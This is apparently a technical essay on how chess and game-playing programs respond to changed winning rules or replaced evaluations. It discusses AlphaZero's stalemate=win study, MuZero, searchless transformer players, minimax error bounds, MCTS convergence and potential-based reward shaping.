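Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. It is a draw in modern chess, though it was a win in shatranj, a medieval ancestor of the game. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess. Eight of them change which moves are legal, for example by abolishing castling or letting pawns move sideways. The ninth, called Stalemate=win, keeps the same legal moves but counts forcing stalemate as a win.

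Leela's method could not handle this change, because D combines stalemates with all other draws. Raising d would also reward repetitions and bare kings. A network that predicted stalemates separately would help, but it would still have learned from games in which the stronger side tried to avoid stalemate and the weaker side tried to reach it.

The researchers avoided the problem by training a new network from random weights for each version. Each network trained for one million steps on games against itself, with 800 simulations per move. When a training game ended in stalemate, the player who had forced it received +1, so the network learned both its values and its move probabilities under the new rule.

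They then had each trained program play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. To estimate piece values, they fitted a formula that predicts the result of a fast game from the difference between the two players' numbers of each type of piece.

| | Ordinary chess | Stalemate=win |
|---|---|---|
| White's score, 1 second per move | 51.8% | 53.0% |
| White's score, 1 minute per move | 50.8% | 51.1% |
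| Value of a knight, in pawns | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| Value of a bishop | 3.33 | 3.13 |
| Value of a rook | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Value of a queen | 9.5 | 8.96 |

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), a later article by the same researchers, reports 2.4% fewer draws under the new rule at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute. They calculated a probability of at least 99.9% that the rule lowers the draw rate in the faster games, and at least 87% in the slower ones. The effect is small, and the evidence for it in the slower games is only moderate.

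The piece values are all measured in pawns, so lower figures in every row could mean that a pawn is worth more. That would make sense, because stalemate lets the defender draw many endings when only a pawn behind. The rook's fall of 15% needs some caution, because the estimate for ordinary chess is high compared with the 4.5 to 5.5 pawns that traditional systems give a rook. Separately trained networks would also produce somewhat different games even under identical rules. Tomašev and colleagues describe the two sets of values as similar.

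### What changed in the play

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, examined the games and found that openings and middlegames were almost the same as in ordinary chess but endgames were very different. A comparison of the policy networks supports his finding about openings. Over the first 20 plies, the ordinary network's preferences were closer to those of the Stalemate=win network than to those of any other version compared.

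The rule can change the result of the simplest endgame, king and pawn against king. With White's king on d6, White's pawn on e7, Black's king on e8 and White to move, White can keep the pawn only by moving the king to e6, which is stalemate. Any other move lets Black capture the pawn, so in ordinary chess White can do no better than draw. Under the new rule, the stalemate is a win for White. A king and two knights can also win against a bare king by stalemate.

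A program could use the new payoff in its search but evaluate positions with a network trained on ordinary chess. If the search reaches the pawn position with one ply left, it finds the stalemate and scores it +1. If the search stops at that position, a network that had learned ordinary chess well would score it about 0. A player deciding many moves earlier whether to exchange into a pawn ending would still get a score based on ordinary chess. The network's estimate was accurate for ordinary chess but is wrong for the new game, even though the position and legal moves are the same.

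AlphaZero's retrained network could learn this for both sides. Kramnik was surprised that the number of decisive games barely rose, since some of the most basic drawn endings had become wins. He explained that the defender usually has enough resources in the middlegame to avoid them. The rule may therefore affect play partly by leading the weaker side to decline exchanges long before a stalemate is possible, and a count of draws would miss this. A program whose network had not been retrained would be more likely to make those exchanges.

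Stalemate ended 37.2% of the decisive games at one second per move and 31% at one minute. The new rule helped less than these figures suggest, because AlphaZero often stalemated its opponent when it could have checkmated. With a king and queen against a bare king, for instance, either ending is available and both score +1, whereas an ordinary program would treat the stalemate as losing half a point.

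AlphaZero was just as indifferent to speed. In one published game, White had a clearly winning position by move 55 but gave checkmate only on move 112. Training had included nothing like Samuel's small reduction for each ply, so a slow win was worth as much as a quick one. (Leela's developers later added a prediction of the number of moves remaining, which the search can use to prefer quicker wins.)

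### Old networks under new winning rules

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested networks in games they were not trained on, including some with different winning conditions. They used Ludii, a system with more than 500 games described in a common language. A network's inputs in Ludii include layers that mark, for example, where each player's pieces stand. To move a network to a new game, the researchers matched layers that contained the same kind of information, even if the two games' rules used that information differently. They tested some networks without further training and others after additional training on the new game.

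They report several successes without retraining, across pairs of games that differ in board size, pieces or winning conditions. If one game requires a line of four pieces and another a line of five, a promising position in the first will often be promising in the second. But if completing a line wins one game and loses the other, the same network would favor the wrong moves until the search reached a finished line. An old evaluation is useful to the extent that positions leading to the old payoff also lead to the new one.

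In a test closer to chess and without search, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's moves in ordinary positions. They then tried it on two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces' starting positions but keeps the usual goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so White still wins by checkmate but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

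The researchers could not use ordinary Stockfish as an opponent in Horde because Black has no king to checkmate, so they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants. They found that the network adapted its strategy to a basic extent across the variants but played worse than programs that search. The gap was smaller against people on the chess site Lichess.

Horde changes the starting position as well as Black's goal, so weak play there can't be attributed to the goal alone. Good play as Black would also be hard to interpret, because capturing undefended pawns is usually sensible in ordinary chess. A network could therefore win many games of Horde as Black without having learned that the goal is to capture all the pawns. Its input describes the board, whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and the move counts, but doesn't indicate that a different winning rule applies.

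## Programs that choose moves without consulting the rules for the end of the game

A program with an outdated evaluation can still play correctly once its search reaches the end of the game and applies the current rules there. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, lacks this safeguard because its search never checks whether the game is over, and several recent chess programs lack it because they don't search at all. Both kinds of program choose moves using learned scores, even when checkmate is one move away.

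### How MuZero searches past the end of a game

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to stop when a simulated game is over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses of the rules with a neural network that learns to simulate the game. It has three parts:

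$$s^0 = h(o_1,\ldots,o_t), \qquad s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function h turns the recent board positions into a set of numbers s<sup>0</sup>, called the hidden state. When the search tries a move a<sup>k</sup>, g computes the next hidden state, and f computes move probabilities **p** and a value v from it. MuZero's tree therefore contains hidden states where AlphaZero's contains chess positions. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the current position. Further down the tree, it relies on f having learned to give illegal moves almost no probability.

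The rules for winning matter only during training. MuZero plays games against itself, and a simulator scores them when they end. Training then takes a position from one of these games, feeds in the next five moves, and adjusts the network so that every value from v<sup>0</sup> to v<sup>5</sup> matches the result. If the game ended within those five moves, the correct value stays the same whatever moves follow. (In video games MuZero also learns to predict points scored along the way. The researchers left this out for board games, so v is the only output that concerns the result.)

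Suppose a simulated line gives checkmate on the third ply. AlphaZero assigns the position +1 and stops searching that line. MuZero uses its network's estimate, perhaps 0.98, and may later simulate moves after the mate and average in their values. If training has worked, those values are also close to +1. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, so not testing for the end of the game during search can't have weakened its play much.

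Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined these impossible continuations in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one search tree, White completed a row after Black had already won, and the value still favoured Black. The researchers then extended 500 games by 100 imaginary moves each. The values stayed accurate for about the first ten moves, although training had covered only five at a time. Positions past the end of the game made up a larger share of the tree near the end of a game and in larger searches. The experiment used a small network and did not include chess, where the values might stay accurate for more or fewer moves.

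### What replacing MuZero's value network would do

Suppose a programmer changes the rules after training so that giving checkmate loses the game. AlphaZero, with its old network, would avoid any mate its search reached. MuZero would keep giving mate because its search does not use the new payoff, which could affect its play only through further training.

Suppose the programmer leaves the rules unchanged but reverses the sign of the value network's output. AlphaZero would still give mate in one, since it scores the mate by the rules. MuZero would score the mate at about −1, which would steer its search toward other moves. But its policy network, which hasn't changed, would still favor the mate, and a short search might not overrule it, as with Leela in Armageddon games. Even MuZero's usual 800 simulations could be too few to try moves to which the policy network had learned to give very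 low probability.

Once training has stopped, MuZero ranks outcomes by its learned values, with some influence from its policy network. A programmer could install a more accurate value network for ordinary chess without changing that ranking. A network trained on different payoffs would replace it, and nothing in the search would limit the effect.

Such a swap would be difficult. The value network takes MuZero's hidden state as input, so a network from another program would be useless until it was trained on those states. The hidden states may also lack information that the new goal requires. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero as learning a model that needs only to yield correct values. In ordinary chess a stalemate and a draw by repetition are both worth 0, so such a model could represent them identically. If it did, a new value network for the version of chess in which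 stalemate wins could not distinguish them. This possibility follows from how MuZero learns, but its hidden states may preserve the difference.

The learned simulation is also less reliable for unfamiliar behaviour. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout, then compared the rewards its model predicted with those the same actions earned. The errors grew as the tested behaviour became less like the behaviour in the training data. The policy network normally steers the search towards familiar actions, which hides this weakness. A value network with a new goal would pull the search away from them, for example into games where both sides try to get mated. Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's models of board games were more accurate than its models of video games, so chess might suffer less.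 I still expect that swapping the value network would make MuZero pursue a different goal, but less effectively.

### Chess without a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, established that a program can play strong chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and gave Stockfish 16 up to 50 milliseconds to score each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They converted each score, c hundredths of a pawn, into a percentage chance of winning:

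$$w = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%. A transformer with 270 million weights learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals, or bins, each percentage fell into. The program computes an expected percentage for every legal move and plays the move with the highest one. This is Shannon's program with one move of lookahead, except that a learned approximation replaces the exact function f.

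The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: people resign when they are losing, even though the program might fail to finish the win; the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the researchers' own tournament, the program rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training scores.

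Later researchers changed both the network and what it learns from. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents DiffuSearch, a model that plans ahead without an explicit search, but acknowledges that even one ply of lookahead with a value network still beats networks that pick a move directly. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, designed a transformer around the geometry of the board and trained it on Leela's self-play games. They tested two ways of using it against the earlier network:

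| Program | Rating | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | 427 |
| Chessformer, playing its most probable move | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, scoring the position after each legal move | 2466 | 152 |

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained Chessformer further on games it played against itself without searching. Their best versions gained about 17 rating points (±8). The original network solved 99.9% of mates in one but 58% of mates in five. Training it on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by about 258 points.

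*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's transformer, playing without search, won all five games against a person rated just over 2100. Miłosz and colleagues prefer the term "master strength" for this kind of network. Online blitz ratings are well above ratings from in-person games, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

Search still adds a lot of playing strength. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela rated 2418 with its value network alone and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, both with search, though these ratings use a different scale from the tournament's. Chessformer has also been most successful when combined with search. It added over 100 rating points to the full Leela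 program, which then beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout tournament.

### Won games that do not end

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in pawns. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all these cases as 100%. The top bin begins at about 99.2%, which corresponds to an advantage of 13 pawns, so a mate in one, a mate in twenty and a material advantage of that size all fall in the same bin. If every winning move scores the same, the scores don't favour moves that bring mate closer.

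In one game, a smaller version of the program could force mate in three but chose a move that forced mate in five. This would have been harmless if the program had followed through with the longer mate. But it keeps no record of its previous choices, so it could start another plan on the next move. As a result, some winning positions ended in draws or even losses.

Stockfish's 100% is a reasonable estimate if Stockfish plays the remaining moves, but here the network had to play them. Suppose the network has a 0.5% chance of throwing away the win on each move. It then fails to win about 2.5% of the time if it needs five more moves, and 26% if it plays aimlessly for sixty.

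The researchers' workaround reintroduced search by using Stockfish. If the program's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked first. The researchers also restored one rule for the end of the game, the draw by repetition. The network can't detect repetitions because its input includes the count for the fifty-move rule but not the earlier positions. The program therefore set a move's score to 50% if it would make a position occur for the third time. It still couldn't foresee an opponent forcing a repetition.

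A network that learns which move to play can also be guided by its move probabilities. Miłosz and colleagues say that Chessformer already converts decided positions well, and they show a rook-and-knight ending in which only one of 24 legal moves gives mate. The value output rates the game as practically decided, but the policy output assigns a probability of 68.7% to the mating move and 26.6% to a useless check. Playing the most probable move therefore finishes the game. The probabilities are learned by imitating a search, so they can favour a finishing move even where the values barely distinguish it from the others.

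Samuel's sense of direction and Stockfish's preference for shorter mates require the search to find an ending or a stored score and count the plies to it. Leela predicts how many plies remain in the game, and this prediction can distinguish moves even when mate lies far beyond the search. If two moves each have a value of 0.99 but predicted lengths of 20 and 60 plies, a bonus of 0.0005 for each ply saved would put the first ahead by 0.02. Like the value, the predicted length is an estimate and can be wrong.

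In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela's moves with perfect play in endings with three or four pieces, counting kings and pawns. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Across 20.7 million positions, a strong network playing its most probable move made 47,586 mistakes, or one in 435. With 400 simulations per move, it made 714 mistakes, or one in 29,000, and none in the endings with three pieces.

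These results show that Leela rarely gives up a win in a single move, but not that it goes on to win those games. Haque and colleagues included only positions where the choice of move could change the result, which leaves out those where every move wins and a program can delay without losing the win. A program could also make no mistakes by this definition and still move its queen back and forth until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. They left open how often that would happen.

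### Can exact values prevent a program from winning?

In a January 2026 forum thread, a chess programmer argued that training a network to reproduce win probabilities exactly would destroy its ability to convert a difficult win. The example was king, bishop and knight against king, where mate typically takes about 60 plies. Every position in which White keeps both pieces is a certain win and so scores 100%. An ordinary search can't reach 60 plies ahead, and the equal scores don't favour moves that drive the black king towards a corner. The program would choose at random among moves that keep both pieces until the fifty-move rule ended the game.

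Whether this is right depends on what the exact values take into account. Suppose they include the fifty-move count and the earlier positions that matter for repetition, and that both kinds of draw are automatic, as they were for AlphaZero. Then Shannon's argument about exact scores applies. The game must end, and a program that always moves to a won position can end it only by giving mate, even if it looks just one ply ahead.

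In the bishop-and-knight ending, suppose mate takes 30 moves and the fifty-move count has just restarted. The program might waste 20 moves, because all of them preserve the win. Once only 30 moves remain before the draw, any further delay would make the mate too late, so the exact value of a wasted move drops from 1 to 0 and the program starts to play perfectly. This happens sooner if the wasted moves have led to a position where mate takes longer than 30 moves.

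Without those counts, the programmer's argument is correct. White can move a queen away and back, and each position is a theoretical win on its own, but the third occurrence is a draw. Including only the fifty-move count, as Ruoss and colleagues did, does not solve this, because the repetition can come long before the count reaches fifty. MuZero's chess network received the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly. That is about as long as the fifty-move rule lets a game continue without a capture or pawn move.

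The programmer also considered a network that learns from its own games. At first such a program wins more often when mate is near, so positions close to mate get higher scores, and the search can use these differences to move towards mate from further away. As play improves, the differences shrink until they are too small to distinguish from the network's errors. The programmer expected progress to stall at that point, with the program winning perhaps 90% of the time from positions far from mate. This seems plausible for a network that lacks the counts. If the network has them, winning every time is at least consistent with exact values.

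Real networks are not exact, though, so relying on the deadline would be risky. At the last moment the program would have to distinguish a mate in 30 from a mate in 31, and one error would forfeit the win. A preference for shorter wins leads it to make progress from the start, which leaves moves to spare if it makes a mistake.

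## When a new evaluation leaves the objective unchanged

Programs that do check for the end of the game are easier to reason about, and several theorems limit how much a change of evaluation can harm them. Unless stated otherwise, the program here searches every move to a fixed depth, passes the scores back by minimax, and scores finished games +1, 0 or −1 according to the rules.

### Evaluations that guarantee perfect play

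In 1986 Christensen and Korf gave two conditions that together make an evaluation perfect. It must give every terminal state its true payoff, and its score must stay constant along best play. In a two-player game, the second condition means that a position has the same score as the successor that is best for the player to move.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. If all of a position's successors are terminal, the position gets the payoff that is best for the player to move, which is its true value. Positions one ply earlier then get their true values for the same reason, and so on back to the opening. For example, if White can move to finished games worth 0, −1 and +1, the position must score +1. If Black can move either to that position or to one worth 0, the position before Black's move must score 0. The evaluation therefore equals Shannon's exact function f, and a program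 that looks one ply ahead plays perfectly.

Neither condition is enough alone. Counting the squares on the board, Samuel's example, satisfies constancy but gives checkmate the wrong score. A material count combined with a test for mate scores finished games correctly, but its score for a position where White is a queen up has to jump from 0.045 to 1 on the way to mate. Samuel's δ measured violations of constancy. His argument that consistent scores amount to looking ahead to the end of the game becomes valid if finished games also get their true scores and the consistency extends to them.

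Small inconsistencies between scores cause limited error. Suppose each position's score differs from the best score among its successors by at most δ. Each ply back from the end of the game adds at most δ to the error, so if the game must end within k plies, the score is off by at most kδ. With 100 plies left and δ = 0.004, the error is at most 0.4.

### Changes that preserve the order of scores

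Minimax uses only comparisons. If a programmer replaces every leaf score v with g(v), where g is a strictly increasing function, each maximum and minimum selects the same leaf as before, because

$$\max\bigl(g(a), g(b)\bigr) = g\bigl(\max(a,b)\bigr),$$

and the same holds for the minimum. The program's moves don't change.

The new evaluation must also preserve the order between finished games and unfinished positions. Cubing the scores does this, since it leaves +1, 0 and −1 unchanged. Adding 0.1 to the score of every unfinished position keeps those positions in order among themselves, but it can change how they rank against finished games. A position that scored −0.05 would now score +0.05, and the program would prefer it to an immediate draw, which scores 0.

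Even cubing the scores, which preserves their order, can change the move chosen by a search that averages them. Suppose White has two moves, Black then chooses between two leaves, and the search has visited both leaves equally often after each move. The leaves score 0.5 and 0.5 after move A, and 0.8 and 0.1 after move B. The average score is higher for A (0.5 against 0.45), but the average of the cubed scores is higher for B (about 0.257 against 0.125).

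| | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
| Minimax, scores cubed | 0.125 | 0.001 | A |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.45 | A |
| Average, scores cubed | 0.125 | 0.257 | B |

Multiplying every score by the same positive number keeps the averages in the same order. It can still change how Monte Carlo tree search behaves, because the bonus for rarely tried moves stays the same size. Multiplying the scores by ten makes that bonus count a tenth as much, unless the programmer also multiplies the bonus's constant by ten.

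### What an inaccurate evaluation can cost

Suppose every leaf score is within e of the position's true value. Taking a maximum or minimum can't enlarge the worst error, so the score that reaches each move at the root is also within e of the truth. Write q for a move's true value and q̂ for the search's score. If a is the best move and the program plays b, then q̂(b) is at least q̂(a), and

$$q(b) \ge \hat q(b) - e \ge \hat q(a) - e \ge q(a) - 2e.$$

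The program therefore loses at most 2e. If a is worth 0.30 and b is worth 0.12, errors of 0.1 could make the program estimate them at 0.20 and 0.22, and it would lose 0.18 by choosing b.

In chess, the true values are +1, 0 and −1, so a move that doesn't preserve the best result gives up at least 1. If e is below 0.5, the program gives up less than 1, and therefore nothing. It may still delay the win in a won position if its evaluation ignores the move count and repetitions. At e = 0.5 the guarantee fails, because a won position and a drawn one could both score 0.5.

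No practical chess evaluation comes close to meeting this condition. A won position with an extra queen has a true value of 1, but Shannon's formula divided by 200 gives it 0.045. The error is 0.955, which makes the bound 1.91, close to the maximum possible loss of 2. A value network that correctly predicts a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of drawing gives a position 0.4, which is 0.6 too low if perfect play wins.

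The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An evaluation that gave every won position 0.045, every drawn one 0 and every lost one −0.045 would always preserve the best result, despite errors as large as Shannon's. Whether an evaluation preserves the best result depends on how its errors vary from one position to another, but the bound uses only the largest error.

### Discounting and deeper search

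In tasks that continue indefinitely, small losses can add up. Researchers often discount later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γ<sup>k</sup> times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* shows that a program looking one step ahead then loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) in total, if its value estimates are off by at most e. Let L be the loss from the state where the program loses most. Its choice there loses at most 2γe, because the errors are in the next states' values, which are discounted by γ. From the next state on, it loses at most L, also discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γe + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

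A search of n steps makes the same choice as a one-step search whose evaluation is itself the result of an (n − 1)-step search, as *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. Each extra step multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the bound becomes

$$\frac{2\gamma^n e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the program loses at most 0.90 with one step of lookahead, 0.35 with ten and 0.12 with twenty. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extends this kind of analysis to minimax.

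Chess has no discount, so γ = 1, the denominator is zero, and the formula gives no limit, although the result of one game can't fall by more than 2. Errors also don't shrink as they move up the tree, so the bound for a single move stays at 2e at any search depth until the search begins to reach finished games. In pathological trees, deeper search can even make typical choices worse.

A programmer could add a discount to make the program prefer quick wins, but Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted value doesn't always mean the program is close to succeeding. With γ = 0.9, a mate 60 plies away is worth about 0.002, so a program could lose almost nothing by this measure and still never give mate.

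### Searching to the end of the game

The mating line in the queen-or-mate example ended in a position that the program never evaluated. If every leaf is terminal, the program doesn't use its evaluation, so replacing it changes no scores. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a nine-ply search from the empty board plays perfectly even if the evaluation returns random numbers.

A forced mate that the search finds outranks any evaluation, even if the search hasn't reached the end of every line. Longer searches often help before they find a mate, too. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes much of AlphaZero's strength to long lookahead, which corrects for imperfections in its position evaluator. That observation is about a good evaluation and doesn't extend to an arbitrary one.

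A complete search from the starting position is infeasible. Alpha-beta can at best reduce Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> continuations to about the square root, 10<sup>60</sup>. Searching these at Stockfish's 70 million positions a second would take more than 10<sup>44</sup> years. Recognising repeated positions would save a great deal of work, but not nearly enough to make the search feasible.

To reach the same limit, Monte Carlo tree search must recognize terminal states and keep returning to every move, however bad it looks, so that it eventually follows every line to the end. It must also spend a shrinking share of its visits on inferior moves, so that its averages approach the minimax values. The evaluation's influence then fades. For example, if a new position scores −0.9 and the next 99 visits to it all end in wins, its average is 0.98. With AlphaZero's selection rule, the policy network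 must give every move a probability above zero, or the search may never try the best move.

Proving that this works has been harder than it looks. Kocsis and Szepesvári argued in 2006 that the usual logarithmic bonus is enough. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found their proof incomplete because it assumes that averages inside the tree converge faster than they probably do. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012) argues that a search guided by an added policy converges however bad that policy is, but its proof closely follows Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis.

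Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a bonus proportional to n<sup>1/4</sup>/n<sub>j</sub><sup>1/2</sup>, in discounted tasks with a single decision-maker. If the evaluation's largest error is ε<sub>0</sub>, the error at the root after n simulations is at most

$$\delta\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}),$$

where δ is now a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. More simulations shrink only the second term. In a tree of fixed depth, part of the evaluation's error can remain however long the program thinks.

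Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a problem from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* in which a player can stop at any of D steps. With D = 20, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but a player who never stops gets 1. A complete binary tree of this depth has about a million leaves, so exhaustive search would be easy. By the paper's formula, AlphaZero's selection rule, with an exploration constant of 4 and a policy network that gives both options equal probability, needs at least 2<sup>256</sup> simulations, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, to reach the best ending once. (The paper gives 2<sup>2048</sup> for this example, which doesn't match its formula.) A long sacrificial combination in chess poses a similar problem, since every chance to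 back out looks better than going on.

### Rewards along the way

A programmer can also guide a learning program by adding rewards during the game, for example for capturing a queen. Badly chosen rewards change what the program learns to do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

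Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The programmer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. A move from s to s′ then earns the additional reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a game that passes through states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>N</sub>, the discounted additions come to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

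The potential of every state between the first and the last cancels, because it is added once and subtracted once. If terminal states have potential zero, only −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) remains. This term is the same for every way of playing from s<sub>0</sub>, so the best policies stay the best.

In chess without a discount, Φ could be White's material advantage in pawns divided by 100:

| Event | Ordinary reward | Potential afterwards | Added reward |
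|---|---|---|---|
| White wins a queen | 0 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| White loses a rook | 0 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| White gives mate | +1 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Total | +1 | | 0 |

The potential must be zero when the game ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without a discount, they are worth 1,000 and 110 after shaping, so the program picks the first even though its reward is lower. If the chess potential were not set to zero at the end of the game, a stalemate with an extra queen would be worth 0.09 more than other draws. The paper also reviews results showing that potential-based rewards preserve the equilibria of games with several players under the same condition.

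Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward without this form changes the best policy in some tasks. Such a reward may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular game whose rules the programmer knows.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that adding rewards based on a potential Φ has the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the starting estimates. Suppose one learner starts with an estimate Q(s, a) for each action and receives the added rewards. Another gets no added rewards but starts with Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Each corrects its estimate by comparing it with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The added reward contributes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's comparison, and the changed starting values contribute the same amount to the second's. Given the same experience, the two therefore make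 identical corrections. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state and so doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate.

A potential is thus an initial guess that experience can correct. The ideal potential is the exact value function, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that a programmer would need to solve the task to obtain it.

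### Planners that can't see to the end

Preserving the best policy doesn't mean preserving the behaviour of a program that can't find it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, consider a planner that looks H steps ahead and then stops. If it receives potential-based rewards, the same cancellation leaves

$$\text{ordinary rewards} + \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

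The last term is the same for every move under consideration, so the planner ranks the moves exactly as it would if it used Φ as its leaf evaluation and received no added rewards. If the programmer set the potential to zero wherever the search stopped, the added rewards would cancel completely and give no guidance.

Replacing a material count with another evaluation therefore amounts to changing the potential. Either change can alter the program's move when search is limited, but would not affect the best policies if search were unlimited.

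Rewards that don't come from a potential can depend on the route to a position. If two lines reach the same position at the same depth, a leaf evaluation adds the same amount to both, while a general reward can favour one of them. This can help a planner that makes mistakes higher in the tree as well as having limited depth, for instance because it samples only a few possible outcomes. It doesn't help a planner whose only limitation is depth, since the exact value function at the leaves already corrects for everything beyond them.

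Sorg and colleagues tested this in small mazes with pits, where the designer's objective was to reach the goal as often as possible. One planner sampled only two outcomes of each action, and another ran 100 tree-search simulations per move. Both planners earned more of the designer's reward with general rewards tuned by a learning procedure than with tuned leaf evaluations. A general reward could, for example, discourage every step beside a pit, while a leaf evaluation affects only the end of a simulated path. For the planner that sampled two outcomes, looking one step ahead with the exact value function at the leaves worked better than looking three steps ahead, because sampling errors accumulated in the deeper tree.

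A designer can do better by giving a limited planner a reward that differs from the designer's own objective. The quantity the search maximises can therefore differ from that objective even when the planner is working as intended.

### A chess program with its evaluation reversed

Now take a chess program with correct payoffs and reverse the sign of its material evaluation, so that being a queen down scores +0.045.

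When no mate is within reach, the program playing White avoids captures and doesn't protect its pieces. If Black takes its queen, it takes Black's queen only if it has no other legal move. It will also offer its queen with check if Black's only legal reply is to capture it. In chess, unlike checkers, players don't have to capture, and minimax assumes that Black plays to lower White's score. The program therefore predicts that Black will leave an undefended white queen alone whenever possible. An ordinary opponent takes it, and the program soon has few pieces left. A deeper search may just find longer ways to force Black to capture.

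Once a mate is within its search depth, the program plays towards the ordinary goal. It gives mate if it can, and if capturing Black's queen is the only way to avoid being mated, it captures the queen, because −0.045 is better than −1. Often this will be too late, because Black has extra pieces and White has no defence left. If the payoffs were reversed too, the program would still neglect its pieces, but it would then choose moves that let Black give mate.

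The argument from search depth applies fully to this program. If every leaf were terminal, reversing the evaluation would change nothing, and the reversed evaluation still cannot override a forced mate within the search. Reversal would also make no difference to Monte Carlo tree search in the limit, provided the search met the conditions for convergence. Neither result is useful for the opening, where the search ends long before the game does.

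Christensen and Korf's theorem doesn't apply, because the score isn't constant along best play, but neither is the ordinary material count. Reversal also doesn't preserve order, since it flips the ranking of unfinished positions and leaves the scores of finished ones unchanged.

The error bound applies here but is nearly useless, because it is almost the same for a sensible evaluation and its opposite. For a won position with an extra queen, reversing the evaluation's sign raises the error only from 0.955 to 1.045 and the bound from 1.91 to 2.09. If the original evaluation had scored such positions 0.9, the errors would have been 0.1 and 1.9, and the bounds would have differed clearly.

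In reward shaping, a reversed material count is a legitimate potential if finished games have potential zero. A program that earned small rewards for losing pieces would lose those rewards again by the end of the game, so its best policy would still be to play good chess. But if its search stops early, the potential acts as the reversed evaluation, by the equivalence that Sorg and colleagues proved, and the program gives its pieces away. A learner that started with these values could correct them from the results of its games, whereas a program with a fixed evaluation would make the same mistakes in every game.

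## Whether the objective lies in the terminal payoffs or in the evaluation

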